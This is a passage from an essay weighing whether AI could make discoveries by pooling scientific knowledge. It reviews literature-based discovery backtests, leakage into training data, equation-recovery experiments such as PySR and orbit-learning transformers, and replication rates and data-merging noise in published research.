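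This backtest counts a material as a success if an abstract mentions it alongside a thermoelectric keyword, even if it turned out to be a poor one. Two other checks concern performance. In quantum-mechanical calculations, the ten highest-ranked candidates had an average power factor (one component of how well a thermoelectric works) 3.6 times that of the candidates as a whole. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the program's ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the measured power factors, compared with 0.31 for the calculations. This is impressive for a program that only counts words, although the abstracts may already have described some of the same measurements. The fields involved were also closely related, and researchers who work on solar cells and thermoelectrics can talk to each other without much trouble.

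In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Sourati and Evans found that a program predicts discoveries much better if it uses data on who wrote each article. They built a network that links each article to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. Their program starts at a property, picks an article that mentions it, picks an author or a material from that article, moves to another article by that author or about that material, and so on. Its predictions are the materials that turn up close to the property on many such walks. A step through an author represents what that person already knows, and a step from one co-author to another represents a conversation.

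On the same materials data as the earlier study, with a cutoff of 2001 and outcomes up to 2018, adding information about authors roughly doubled the share of correct predictions. Sourati and Evans also tried matching about 4,000 approved drugs to 100 diseases, and the added information raised precision by 43 percent. The largest gain was for COVID-19. Within a year, 36 to 38 percent of the drugs and vaccines the program picked were in clinical trials, compared with 10 percent of those picked from text alone. (The paper describes this as an improvement of 350 to 400 percent, but its figures give 260 to 280 percent.) Entering a trial only means that doctors thought a drug worth testing. Hydroxychloroquine, for example, entered many COVID-19 trials but failed in the large ones.

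Sourati and Evans explain that their models "succeed by predicting human predictions and the scientists who will make them". This is a problem for using backtests as evidence about superintelligence. A program scores well on a backtest by naming discoveries that people were about to make, and naming one that people would not have made for another century would lower its score.

Their work also suggests that fields are connected largely through individual scientists. If two literatures have no scientists in common, the program rarely links them. *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which reuses their benchmark, similarly treats scientists who publish in weakly connected domains as the paths between them. An AI that had read both literatures would not need to wait for such a person. Sourati and Evans therefore also reversed their method to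 look for plausible pairs that few living scientists were in a position to consider. They call the results "alien" hypotheses and report that these outperform published discoveries. A backtest can hardly confirm this, because people will have tried very few of these hypotheses, so a real test would require trying a batch in the laboratory.

More data did not guarantee better results. The network method discards nearly all the text of the abstracts, yet it outperformed the word-based method even when Sourati and Evans ignored who wrote the papers. They suspect that vague words in the abstracts mislead the word-based program. A more capable program would presumably be misled less easily.

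### How leakage inflates a backtest

Researchers can fairly easily keep later findings out of a small program's training data. Tshitoyan and colleagues could train each version of theirs from scratch on old abstracts alone. Training a large language model this way is very expensive, so researchers usually test an existing model and rely on the developer's stated cutoff date, though text from after that date can still leak into the training data.

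Suppose a model can predict 20 percent of the discoveries it hasn't seen, but 30 percent of the discoveries in a test appear in its training data. If it gets all of those right and 20 percent of the rest, it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44 percent, so leakage has more than doubled its score.

Later information can get into a model's training data in several ways. A developer may use newer text in the final stages of training. A finding may circulate as a preprint or conference talk long before its official publication, so a paper published after the cutoff can contain results that were available before it. Hassabis's proposed test, in which an AI would learn nothing from later than 1910, would require removing the modern introductions and footnotes from digitised old books. Asking a current model to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome tests nothing, because articles about text mining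 have described that discovery for decades. One useful check is to compare the model's scores on discoveries from shortly before and shortly after its cutoff, since a sharp drop suggests that it was remembering the earlier ones.

### Theories built from 13,744 papers

Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, backtested general claims instead of single links. Their program, THEORIZER, takes a question, finds up to 100 papers on it, and uses a language model to extract the relevant results from each. It then uses a language model to propose laws that generalise those results, and to state when each law should hold and the evidence for it. A law can be as simple as a statement that one thing increases another. From 13,744 papers, the program produced 2,856 theories, most containing one or two laws.

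The language model that wrote the theories, GPT-4.1, has a reported cutoff of June 2024. THEORIZER could also read papers from the following year, and Jansen and colleagues tested the theories against papers from July to December 2025. The gap of a year between the model's cutoff and the test is a decent protection against leakage, though some of the later papers may have been online as preprints before July. A second language model turned each law into about five predictions and judged whether any of 4,554 new papers supported or contradicted them. The researchers told the program to aim either for accuracy or for novelty, and ran each version both with the papers and from the model's memory alone:

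| | Tested predictions that new papers supported | Laws that at least one new paper tested |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming for accuracy, from memory | 88% | 45% |
| Aiming for accuracy, with papers | 90% | 51% |
| Aiming for novelty, from memory | 34% | 4% |
| Aiming for novelty, with papers | 61% | 16% |

Reading the papers made almost no difference to the success rate of the cautious laws, because a model can write many of these from safe generalisations about AI that it already knows. It made a large difference to the success rate of the novel laws, but most of those went untested, so the comparison rests on few cases. New papers tested only 121 from the version that read papers and 34 from the version that worked from memory. Jansen and colleagues also note that negative results often go unpublished, which makes contradicting evidence harder to find and probably inflates the success rates of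 all four versions.

"Novel" also has a limited meaning here. A law counted as novel if it did not appear in the roughly 70 papers that the program had retrieved on the subject, so it could already have been published elsewhere. When THEORIZER was set to generate accurate laws from the retrieved papers, judges found that 82 percent of the laws extended the scope of something known, while 36 percent proposed a new effect.

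The experiment tests reading widely within one field. All the papers were about AI and language processing, partly because so much of that literature is free to download. It therefore does not test the second condition, since nobody doubts that researchers benefit from reading other papers in their own subject. In principle, the method could be run on two distant literatures at once to see whether the theories improve or only become more unusual.

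### Patel's question

Large language models are trained on papers from nearly every field, so one might expect them to make connections like Swanson's often. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking why the models, which had memorised almost all human knowledge, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The post's author had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and that people just hadn't asked for them, but was less sure by 2025.

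The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen offered two possible answers later that year in the essay *LLM Daydreaming*. The first is that the models are frozen after training and cannot learn from their own thoughts. Gwern compares them to people with amnesia who cannot form new memories, and knows of no such person who has produced a major new idea. The second is that nothing makes the models look for connections unprompted. They run only when someone gives them a task, so they have no equivalent of the mind-wandering in which a person may suddenly link two things learned years apart.

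Gwern proposes a "day-dreaming loop" in which a program picks two stored facts at random and a model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model grades the result, and the program adds anything good to the store, where it can combine with other facts. Nearly all pairs would be worthless. Gwern guesses, very roughly, that the daydreaming might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and few customers would pay that for an occasional insight. Trying only closely related facts would cost less, but the valuable pairs may be the distantly related ones.

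Judging the results may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of the search. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs. If considering each pair cost a hundredth of a cent (an invented price), the whole search would cost $50 million, and large AI companies spend far more than that on training. Gwern's proposal relies on judging ideas being easier than having them, but a grader that wrongly passed one worthless pair in 10,000 would leave about 50 million false leads.

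The THEORIZER experiment gives some evidence on this. Jansen and colleagues had the model that wrote the laws estimate how likely they were to be true. It slightly underestimated the cautious laws, expecting 79 to 83 percent to hold when the new papers supported 88 to 90 percent. It overestimated the novel laws, expecting 67 percent of those written from memory and 76 percent of those written with papers to hold, when the new papers supported 34 and 61 percent. The model's judgement was worst on unusual ideas, which are the ones the loop would need it to judge, though part of the gap may come from the backtest, since papers had tested so few of the novel laws. The experiment also supports Gwern on another point. When the researchers repeatedly asked the model the same question, it soon produced only duplicates from memory but kept more variety when given papers, so a model evidently won't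 always use a fact it has in memory.

Patel's premise is now out of date. An AI's work on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős has since connected two branches of mathematics, and laboratories have tested some hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist. People chose these problems and set the systems to work on them, so the cases do not refute Gwern. If anything, they suggest that the joke that nobody had asked was partly right.

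### Models trained on data from several fields

Shirley Ho's group, Polymathic AI, trains its models on measurements and simulations from many sciences instead of on papers. A test of whether the variety helps has to hold the amount of data fixed. For example, one model might train on a million simulations of ocean currents, and another on 100,000 simulations from each of ten fields, including the ocean. If the second model predicts currents better, the variety helped. If the second model instead trains on the same million ocean simulations plus nine million from other fields, its advantage may come only from having more data.

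In December 2024, Polymathic AI released two collections of training data that total 115 terabytes, according to the University of Cambridge, which took part. The Multimodal Universe contains hundreds of millions of astronomical observations and makes up most of that total. The Well contains a little over 15 terabytes of computer simulations in 16 datasets, covering such things as biological systems, sound waves and supernovae. The Cambridge astronomer Miles Cranmer hoped that models trained on such data might uncover patterns that no human can see, because nobody has had both that breadth of knowledge and the ability to compress it into one framework. The team was only beginning to train models on the data when it released them.

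In its announcement, the University of Cambridge asks what exploding stars can teach us about blood flowing through an artery. All the simulations in the Well solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities change across space and time, so the two subjects are more closely related than they sound. Someone who is good at such equations can move from stars to arteries more easily than from either to a subject like Sanskrit grammar. Like titotal's computer-generated apple, the simulations also contain only the physics that people programmed into them. A model trained on the Well could not find a law of nature that was absent from the code, but it could learn to solve known equations faster, which is one of the project's aims, and it might reveal something about the solutions that people have missed.

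The group has since trained models on this kind of data. In *Walrus*, McCabe and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained on nineteen kinds of simulation, including plasmas, sound and the flow of ordinary fluids. It predicts how such systems develop more accurately than earlier models of its type. But Walrus also has a new design, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the variety of its data. AION-1, another of the group's models, learned from more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars in five sky surveys. These observations come from different instruments, but all of them are from astronomy.

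*Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (Wiesner et al., 2025) presents the General Physics Transformer, which comes closer to what Ho has in mind. Wiesner and colleagues trained it on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, including shock waves, heat convection and fluids flowing around solid objects, without giving it the equations. It could predict the behavior of some physical systems absent from its training data, so knowledge did transfer, though from some kinds of flow to others. The paper mainly compares the model with other neural network designs. Isolating the effect of breadth would require training the same design on an equal amount of data from a single kind of flow. The start-up Lila Sciences also claims that its models gain from training across scientific domains, but such a claim from a company needs a published test before it can carry much weight.

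A result from biology suggests that a large quantity of data may not be enough to improve predictions. Several groups have trained foundation models on records of gene activity in millions of individual cells, hoping to predict the effects of altering a gene. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared five of these models and two other deep-learning programs with deliberately simple methods in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). For experiments that altered two genes at once, for instance, the simple method just added up the effects of altering each one alone. None of the seven programs did better than the simple methods.

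The cells came from many tissues and laboratories, but all the data were from cell biology, so this is not evidence against combining distant sciences. It does show that training a model on an enormous amount of data can help very little with a particular question. Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues also found that training on the big collections of ordinary cells helped only slightly more than starting from random numbers, while training on data from other gene-altering experiments helped more. Those experiments show what changes when a gene is altered, while the data from ordinary cells show which genes are active together.

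## Experiments in recovering equations from data

In its strongest form, the claim is that an AI could discover new laws, not just fit equations to data. Researchers usually test whether a program can find a law by giving it data that follow a known equation and checking whether it recovers that equation. Programs have succeeded when the data were precise and people had built suitable assumptions into the search. Without those assumptions, a model can predict the data almost perfectly and still give the wrong law.

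### How a computer searches for a formula

In ordinary curve fitting, a person chooses the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the constants. In symbolic regression the computer searches for the form too. It stores each candidate formula as a tree. For 3x + 2, the top of the tree is the plus sign, with one branch leading to 2 and the other to a multiplication sign, which in turn branches to 3 and x. The search typically runs like this:

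1. Generate many small trees at random and measure how well each formula fits the data.
2. Discard most of the bad ones and make altered copies of the rest. An alteration might turn the multiplication sign into a plus, add a term, or replace a whole branch.
3. Adjust the constants in the new formulas, measure the fit again, and repeat for thousands of rounds.

The search needs a penalty for complexity, because a long enough formula can pass exactly through any set of points, including their errors. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, describe how a widely used program called PySR applies one. It lists the candidates in order of complexity and scores each by how much it reduces the error per added symbol, compared with the one before it. Suppose a formula with five symbols has an error of 10, one with seven has an error of 1, and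 one with fifteen has an error of 0.9. The second formula scores 9/2, or 4.5, and the third scores only 0.1/8, or about 0.01, so the second is the better choice.

People have written programs to recover equations from data for almost fifty years. Pat Langley's BACON (1977) used rules of thumb. If one quantity rose as another fell, it tried their product, and if they rose together, it tried their ratio. Given the planets' distances from the Sun, D, and the lengths of their years, P, it tried D/P, then D²/P, and then the product of those two, D³/P², which is the same for every planet. AI Feynman (2020), by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, uses a neural network to look for symmetries that let it split a hard problem into easier ones. Miles Cranmer's PySR, free software released the same year, works mainly by mutating and selecting candidate equations.

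### Kepler's third law from two planets

BACON's result is Kepler's third law, which a person can recover with a calculator. Assume that a planet's year, T, depends on its distance from the Sun, a, through some power k, so that T = c × aᵏ. Two planets are enough to find the exponent:

k = ln(T₂/T₁) / ln(a₂/a₁)

Mercury's distance is 0.387 times Earth's and its year lasts 0.241 Earth years. For Saturn the figures are 9.54 and 29.5. Saturn is therefore 24.7 times as far out as Mercury and takes 122 times as long to go round, and ln 122 / ln 24.7 is 1.50. Venus, with a distance of 0.723 and a year of 0.615, gives the same exponent when paired with Earth. But the two pairs respond very differently to a mistake:

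| Planets | Ratio of distances | Exponent | Exponent after a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury and Saturn | 24.7 | 1.50 | 1.48 (Saturn's distance too large) |
| Venus and Earth | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.76 (Venus's distance too large) |

An astronomer who used the exponent of 1.48 would calculate an Earth year about a week too short. One who used 1.76 and started from Earth would calculate a Saturn year of 53 Earth years instead of 29.5. The error behind each exponent is the same size, but on the logarithmic scale it is 1.5 percent of the gap between Mercury and Saturn and 15 percent of the gap between Venus and Earth.

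More data of the same kind reduces error slowly, because averaging shrinks independent errors only by the square root of the number of measurements. It would take about a hundred pairs like Venus and Earth to match the accuracy of the single pair of Mercury and Saturn. A wide range of conditions therefore limits the error in an equation better than a large number of similar points. This supports pooling data, as long as the sources extend the range over which the same quantities have been measured.

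An equation can have the right exponent and still not be universal. Jupiter's moons follow the same power of 1.5 as the planets, but with a different constant, because the constant depends on the mass of the central body. Newton's law of gravitation covers both cases because it includes that mass, which Kepler's formula omits.

### How much noise hides a formula

Kepler gave up circular orbits partly because his best circular model of Mars's orbit missed some of Tycho Brahe's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width. Older observations were accurate only to about ten arcminutes, so nobody could have detected the error with them.

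Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, measured this effect. They took two formulas, computed outputs for random inputs between −2 and 2, and added random errors. They varied the typical size of the errors and the number of data points, from 25 to 400. A program then looked for the formula that gave the shortest total description of the data, counting both the formula and the errors it left over. If another formula gave a shorter description than the true one, the researchers counted the true one as unlearnable, since someone with only the data would have no reason to choose it.

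With 100 points from the first formula, the true formula was always the best when the typical error was below about 0.6. Between 0.6 and 2, it was the best for some sets of data and not for others. Above 2 it almost never was, and above about 3 the program mostly preferred trivial formulas, such as a constant. The change was abrupt, and larger data sets moved it to higher levels of noise. For large data sets, the limit is roughly:

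s = √( V × N / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) )

Here, s is the typical error above which the true formula can no longer be recovered, V is the variance of the true formula's output, N is the number of points and k is the number of constants in the true formula. Δ measures how much less plausible the true formula looked than a constant before anyone saw the data. The value of s is an upper bound, because a third formula may beat the true one at a lower noise level.

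No method can get past the limit with the same data and prior expectations, but a superintelligence might change both. In an invented example, a formula has three constants, 1,000 data points and a Δ of 20. If knowledge from another field made the true formula look less strange and so halved Δ, the tolerable noise would rise by about a quarter. Quadrupling the data would nearly double it. With enough data, the true formula is learnable at any finite level of noise. But the theory assumes that errors are independent and average to zero, and errors shared across a faulty instrument's readings violate both assumptions.

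The noise also impairs prediction less than it impairs understanding. Above the limit, the program had the wrong formula, but its forecasts were still about as accurate as the noise allowed.

### Equations that a language model has not memorised

Unlike an evolutionary search, a large language model is trained on a great deal of physics text and can propose formulas that make scientific sense. This training also makes the model hard to test, because the usual benchmark contains 100 well-known physics equations, and the model may recognise one from the names of its variables.

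Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *LLM-SRBench*. On the standard problems, a language model's error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests recall rather than a gradual search. Their own benchmark has 239 problems. For 111 of them, they solved a known equation for a different variable. For example, a model that has memorized the formula for the force between two masses might have to find the distance between them, given the masses and the force. The other 128 add an invented but plausible term to a familiar one. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction might depend on the usual kA² and also on kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

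The researchers removed any transformed problem that a language model could solve without seeing the data. They also asked three models to guess the equations without the data. The best, GPT-4o-mini, got 7 percent of the transformed problems right, and none of those with invented terms in chemistry, biology or materials science. With the data and up to 1,000 calls to a model per problem, the best results were 31.5 percent on the transformed problems and 28.1 percent on the invented ones. These scores count only answers with the correct form, because a formula can fit the numbers closely and still be wrong. GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 94.6 percent of a sample.

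The scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. All three models were small or already old in 2025, and newer methods, such as the one in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), have since tackled the same problems. Every problem in the benchmark also has a fairly short formula as its answer, so even a high score would not show how well such formulas describe data that did not come from one, which may include much of the data in biology. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues raise the same question about how well short formulas work in their own research.

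### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a system that predicts well has also found the underlying law. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also gives the force on it.

Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law from the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a neural network on the first 30 years to predict each body's acceleration. One part of the network computed something like a force between each pair of bodies, and the researchers ran PySR on 500 outputs from that part. The best-scoring of more than 100 million formulas had the correct form, with force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. It predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. The network also had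 to estimate the masses, and its average error fell from 9 percent to 1.6 percent after the researchers replaced its force calculation with the formula.

They had built a lot of physics into the network:

- Every body acts on every other, and the forces on a body add up.
- The forces between two bodies are equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law.
- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by a fixed number of its own, which is Newton's second law.
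- Only relative positions matter, and the laws are the same in every direction.

The network also handled distances on a logarithmic scale, which made forces of very different sizes easier to learn. So the program found the inverse-square formula, but people supplied most of the rest of Newtonian mechanics. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery was possible only with such assumptions, and they present the method as a tool for scientists. The data were also cleaner than raw observations because they came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions from a model of the solar system. That model is fitted to observations and already contains the law of gravity.

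Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, also studied planetary motion, but did not build Newton's laws into their model. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

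To find out what the model had learned, the researchers used a test called an inductive bias probe, which infers a model's assumptions from how it generalises from very little data. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, in which the answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics. They retrained a copy of the model on each dataset and looked at its answers for other orbits. A model that had organised its knowledge around those quantities would give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This one often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

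They then retrained the model to predict the force on each planet and used PySR to find a formula for its predictions. They got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. PySR found the correct law every time when they applied it to the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

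A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests why this happens. Models trained on records of games almost always proposed legal moves. When the researchers had some of the models reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The training rewarded the models for predicting moves, and they learned roughly as much about the board as they needed to do that.

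Part of the orbit test was unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, and the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another. But the force on a planet depends on its mass, so no reasoner, however intelligent, could work out that force in a new system from the positions alone. Lemos and colleagues had the same problem, and their mass estimates were worst for bodies that barely affect others. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by revealing the true force at two moments in each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body's pull moves the other. The resulting formula was still wrong, because it made the force fall exponentially with distance.

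They also gave three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. But this was a small test of models from the first half of 2025, and the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking only whether AI had made the leap from prediction to understanding yet, not whether it could.

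Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed objection in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributing much of the failure to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the model had to learn from examples which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it had learned this layout only roughly, so that a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A model can't find a law that depends on distances if it can't measure them reliably.

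They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small mistakes would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's forces, they also had to restrict how far back the model could look. With a long record of past positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. If it sees only the last two positions, it needs something like this rule:

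next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Under this restriction, the model cannot predict well without working out the acceleration, which depends on the force. Liu and colleagues report that representations of the force did appear inside the model.

These assumptions are much weaker than the ones Lemos and colleagues used, and a standard design can learn forces with them. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. The long-memory and short-memory models both predict orbits, and only someone who already had Newton's theory would know to keep the short-memory one. A superintelligence could try thousands of such restrictions by itself and keep the model that still worked in unfamiliar conditions, but it would need data from those conditions, such as the paths of comets or falling objects.

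### Discoveries that contradict the record

In all these experiments, the answer agreed with the data. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that systems trained on existing knowledge can make the greatest discoveries, because those contradict what experts believed at the time. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he responds to Dario Amodei's prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into five to ten years. Wolf thinks this would take a system that asks questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. According to Fortune (2025), he calls present models "yes-men on servers" and compares great science to inventing the game of Go rather than mastering it.

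Wolf's argument is stronger for a model trained on scientists' writing than for one trained on their measurements. In 1540 nearly every book on astronomy put the Earth at the centre, so a model that imitated those books would have done the same, but the recorded positions of the planets did not contradict Copernicus. In 1900 the textbooks supported Newton, but the measurements of Mercury did not quite fit his theory, so a system that gave priority to measurements would have had a reason to doubt the textbooks.

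Data can show that a theory is wrong without showing what should replace it. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that he could account for Mercury's unexplained drift of 43 arcseconds a century by changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. A symbolic regression program would propose much the same fix, since adjusting one constant removes the error. But the same change would make the Moon's orbit turn by about an extra 140 arcseconds a century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out. Data from a second body had shown that the fitted equation was false, but they did not point to the right theory. Mercury's drift was essentially one number, and countless formulas with one adjustable constant could match it. A search might have found the small extra term that general relativity adds to a planet's motion without finding the idea of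 curved spacetime that explains it.

Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI that knows nothing from after about 1910 could come up with that idea. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* gives the cutoff as 1911 and reports his view that an AI that succeeded would have artificial general intelligence, meaning the full range of human mental abilities.

The test suits the claim about pooled knowledge unusually well, because several of the main ideas and observations behind general relativity had already been published in different fields. Astronomers had reported the drift in Mercury's orbit, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had suggested in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. He still needed a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, to direct him to the right geometry. The exact cutoff date matters because Einstein and Grossmann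 published a draft of the theory in 1913.

By 2026, language models trained on old texts could in principle attempt such a test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents one, TypewriterLM, and uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test whether it and similar models can recall events from after their cutoffs. The models generally showed little knowledge of later events, but the paper warns that this does not rule out leakage. A model that can't recall events from before its cutoff will also fail to recall later ones, even if its training data includes some modern text.

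The bigger obstacle at present is that these models are weak. GPT-1900, a related model with 3.3 billion parameters, was trained on texts up to 1900. It scored 37 percent on easy school science questions and 24 percent on harder ones, where guessing would get about 25 percent on either set. Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, which puts the model at a disadvantage, but a model at this level has no realistic chance of inventing relativity, and its failure would be almost no evidence about what a superintelligence could do. A stronger model would probably need far more text than survives from before 1911. Developers could ask a modern AI to write more, but that AI would already know about relativity and could reveal it in the text.

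## Audits of the research data that would be pooled

The orbit experiments used calculated positions, which contain almost no errors. Much of the data a superintelligence would pool is far less reliable. When researchers repeated published studies in psychology, social science and biomedicine, about half or fewer of the findings held up. Combining accurate data from different laboratories can also create errors that none of them made. AI can already find some of these faults by reading and calculating, but others will remain until someone takes new measurements, however intelligent the AI is.

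### Replication rates

To replicate a finding, researchers test the same claim on new data. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, tried to replicate 100 studies from three leading journals. For *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers but completed only 50. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail for another laboratory to plan a repeat without asking the original scientists. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2025), the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on attempts to replicate more than 40 experiments from Brazilian papers. Each experiment used one of three common laboratory methods.

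The newest project is SCORE, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. Its teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, in subjects including economics, education and sociology. They published the results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026).

| Project | Sample | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies | A significant result in the same direction | 36% |
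| Cancer biology (2021) | 112 effects from the repeated experiments | Passing at least three of five statistical tests | 46% |
| Brazilian biomedicine (2025) | More than 40 experiments | Five criteria, applied separately | 15 to 45% |
| SCORE (2026) | 164 papers | A significant result with the same pattern | 49% |

Replication rates depend heavily on the criterion. SCORE's teams tried thirteen criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29 to 75 percent. The finding that effects shrink when studies are repeated is more consistent. In SCORE, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats, and in the cancer project, the median positive effect was 85 percent smaller in the repeats.

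None of the four projects covers physics or chemistry, so the rates can't be applied to science as a whole. Even within biology, some sources are much better than others. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, is unusually clean, for example.

### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. One reason is that a replication can miss a real effect by chance. SCORE's replications had a median 99.6 percent probability of detecting an effect as large as the original one. For a correlation of 0.25, that requires about 330 people. But if the true correlation is 0.10, the same 330 people give only a 44 percent chance of a significant result. Original studies tend to overstate effects because journals prefer significant results, and a small study of a weak effect reaches significance only if the effect happens to look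 larger than it is.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50 percent chance of being true, and then an attempt to repeat the original study fails. If the effect must be either zero or as large as the original study reported, the failure lowers that chance to less than 1 percent. If a true effect would have a correlation of 0.10, the failure lowers it only to about 36 percent.

Replications also differ from the original studies in ways that may matter. SCORE's researchers ask how to repeat a 2009 study of American voters that used President Obama as an example. A team today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the country where the volunteers live, and each choice tests a slightly different claim. A successful replication also doesn't rule out a confounder, since a correlation that comes from one will usually replicate.

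An AI that could predict which findings would replicate could give those findings more weight. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that human forecasters in SCORE predicted 76 to 78 percent of the outcomes correctly, while none of three automated systems was consistently effective. Andrew Tyner, one of the researchers, told The New York Times (2026) that the machine predictions were "still not that impressive". SCORE began in 2019, so these results are weak evidence about current models. A superintelligence would probably notice weak designs and implausible statistics better than the human forecasters did, but it would have more trouble identifying a well-designed study whose result was due to chance.

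A superintelligent AI could also go back to the original data, if they were available. SCORE's teams could get data for only 24 percent of 600 papers. They reproduced 77 percent of the papers' results exactly when they had both the data and the computer code, but only 11 percent when they had to rebuild a dataset from public sources such as a census.

Results also depended on how the data were analysed. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, making their own reasonable choices about how to do so. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, although 74 percent led to the same conclusion. An AI could run every reasonable analysis and report the full range of answers, which few human teams have time to do.

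### Conclusions that need several findings

An AI that makes discoveries by connecting papers relies on more than one finding at a time. If each finding holds with probability 0.6, independently of the others, a conclusion that needs three of them holds with probability:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 0.22

Swanson's argument for fish oil needed two findings to hold. If each independently had a 60% chance of holding, the chance of both holding would be 36%. An AI looking for exciting connections might do worse, because the Open Science Collaboration found that surprising results replicated less often.

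A chain of reasoning is much more likely to be right in fields with firmer findings. If each step holds with probability 0.95, a chain of ten steps has about a 60 percent chance of being right.

Pooling can also make a conclusion more reliable. Suppose three findings from different fields each support the same conclusion, and any one of them would be enough. If each has a 0.6 chance of being right, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, so the conclusion holds with a probability of about 0.94. A system that had read everything could favour conclusions with several independent lines of support, and this seems the best reason to pool unreliable findings. The lines must be independent because three papers that analyse the same survey, or use the same badly calibrated instrument, may all be wrong together.

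### How merging sound data adds error

Two laboratories can both measure correctly and still produce numbers that don't belong in the same column. Drug researchers often report a compound's IC50, the concentration that halves the activity of an enzyme. For a drug that competes with the enzyme's normal target molecule, the standard formula is:

IC50 = Ki × (1 + S / Km)

Ki measures how tightly the drug binds, and a lower value means a stronger drug. S is the concentration in the test of the molecule the enzyme acts on, and Km is a constant of the enzyme. The experimenter chooses S, so the IC50 depends partly on how the experiment was set up.

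Suppose the first laboratory sets the substrate concentration, S, equal to Km, tests a drug with a Ki of 20, and gets an IC50 of 40. The second sets S to ten times Km, tests a drug that binds twice as tightly, with a Ki of 10, and gets an IC50 of 110. Anyone who merges the two results without correcting for S will conclude that the weaker drug is nearly three times as potent. Neither laboratory made a mistake, and repeating either experiment would give the same number.

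In *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources Is a Source of Significant Noise*, Landrum and Riniker (2024) measured how much noise comes from merging drug measurements from different sources. They used ChEMBL, a large public database of drug measurements from the literature, and looked for compounds that different laboratories had tested against the same target. When the data had been only minimally checked, almost 65 percent of the paired values differed by more than a factor of two, and 27 percent by more than a factor of ten. The two sets of results would rank a given pair of compounds in the same order only about three-quarters of the time.

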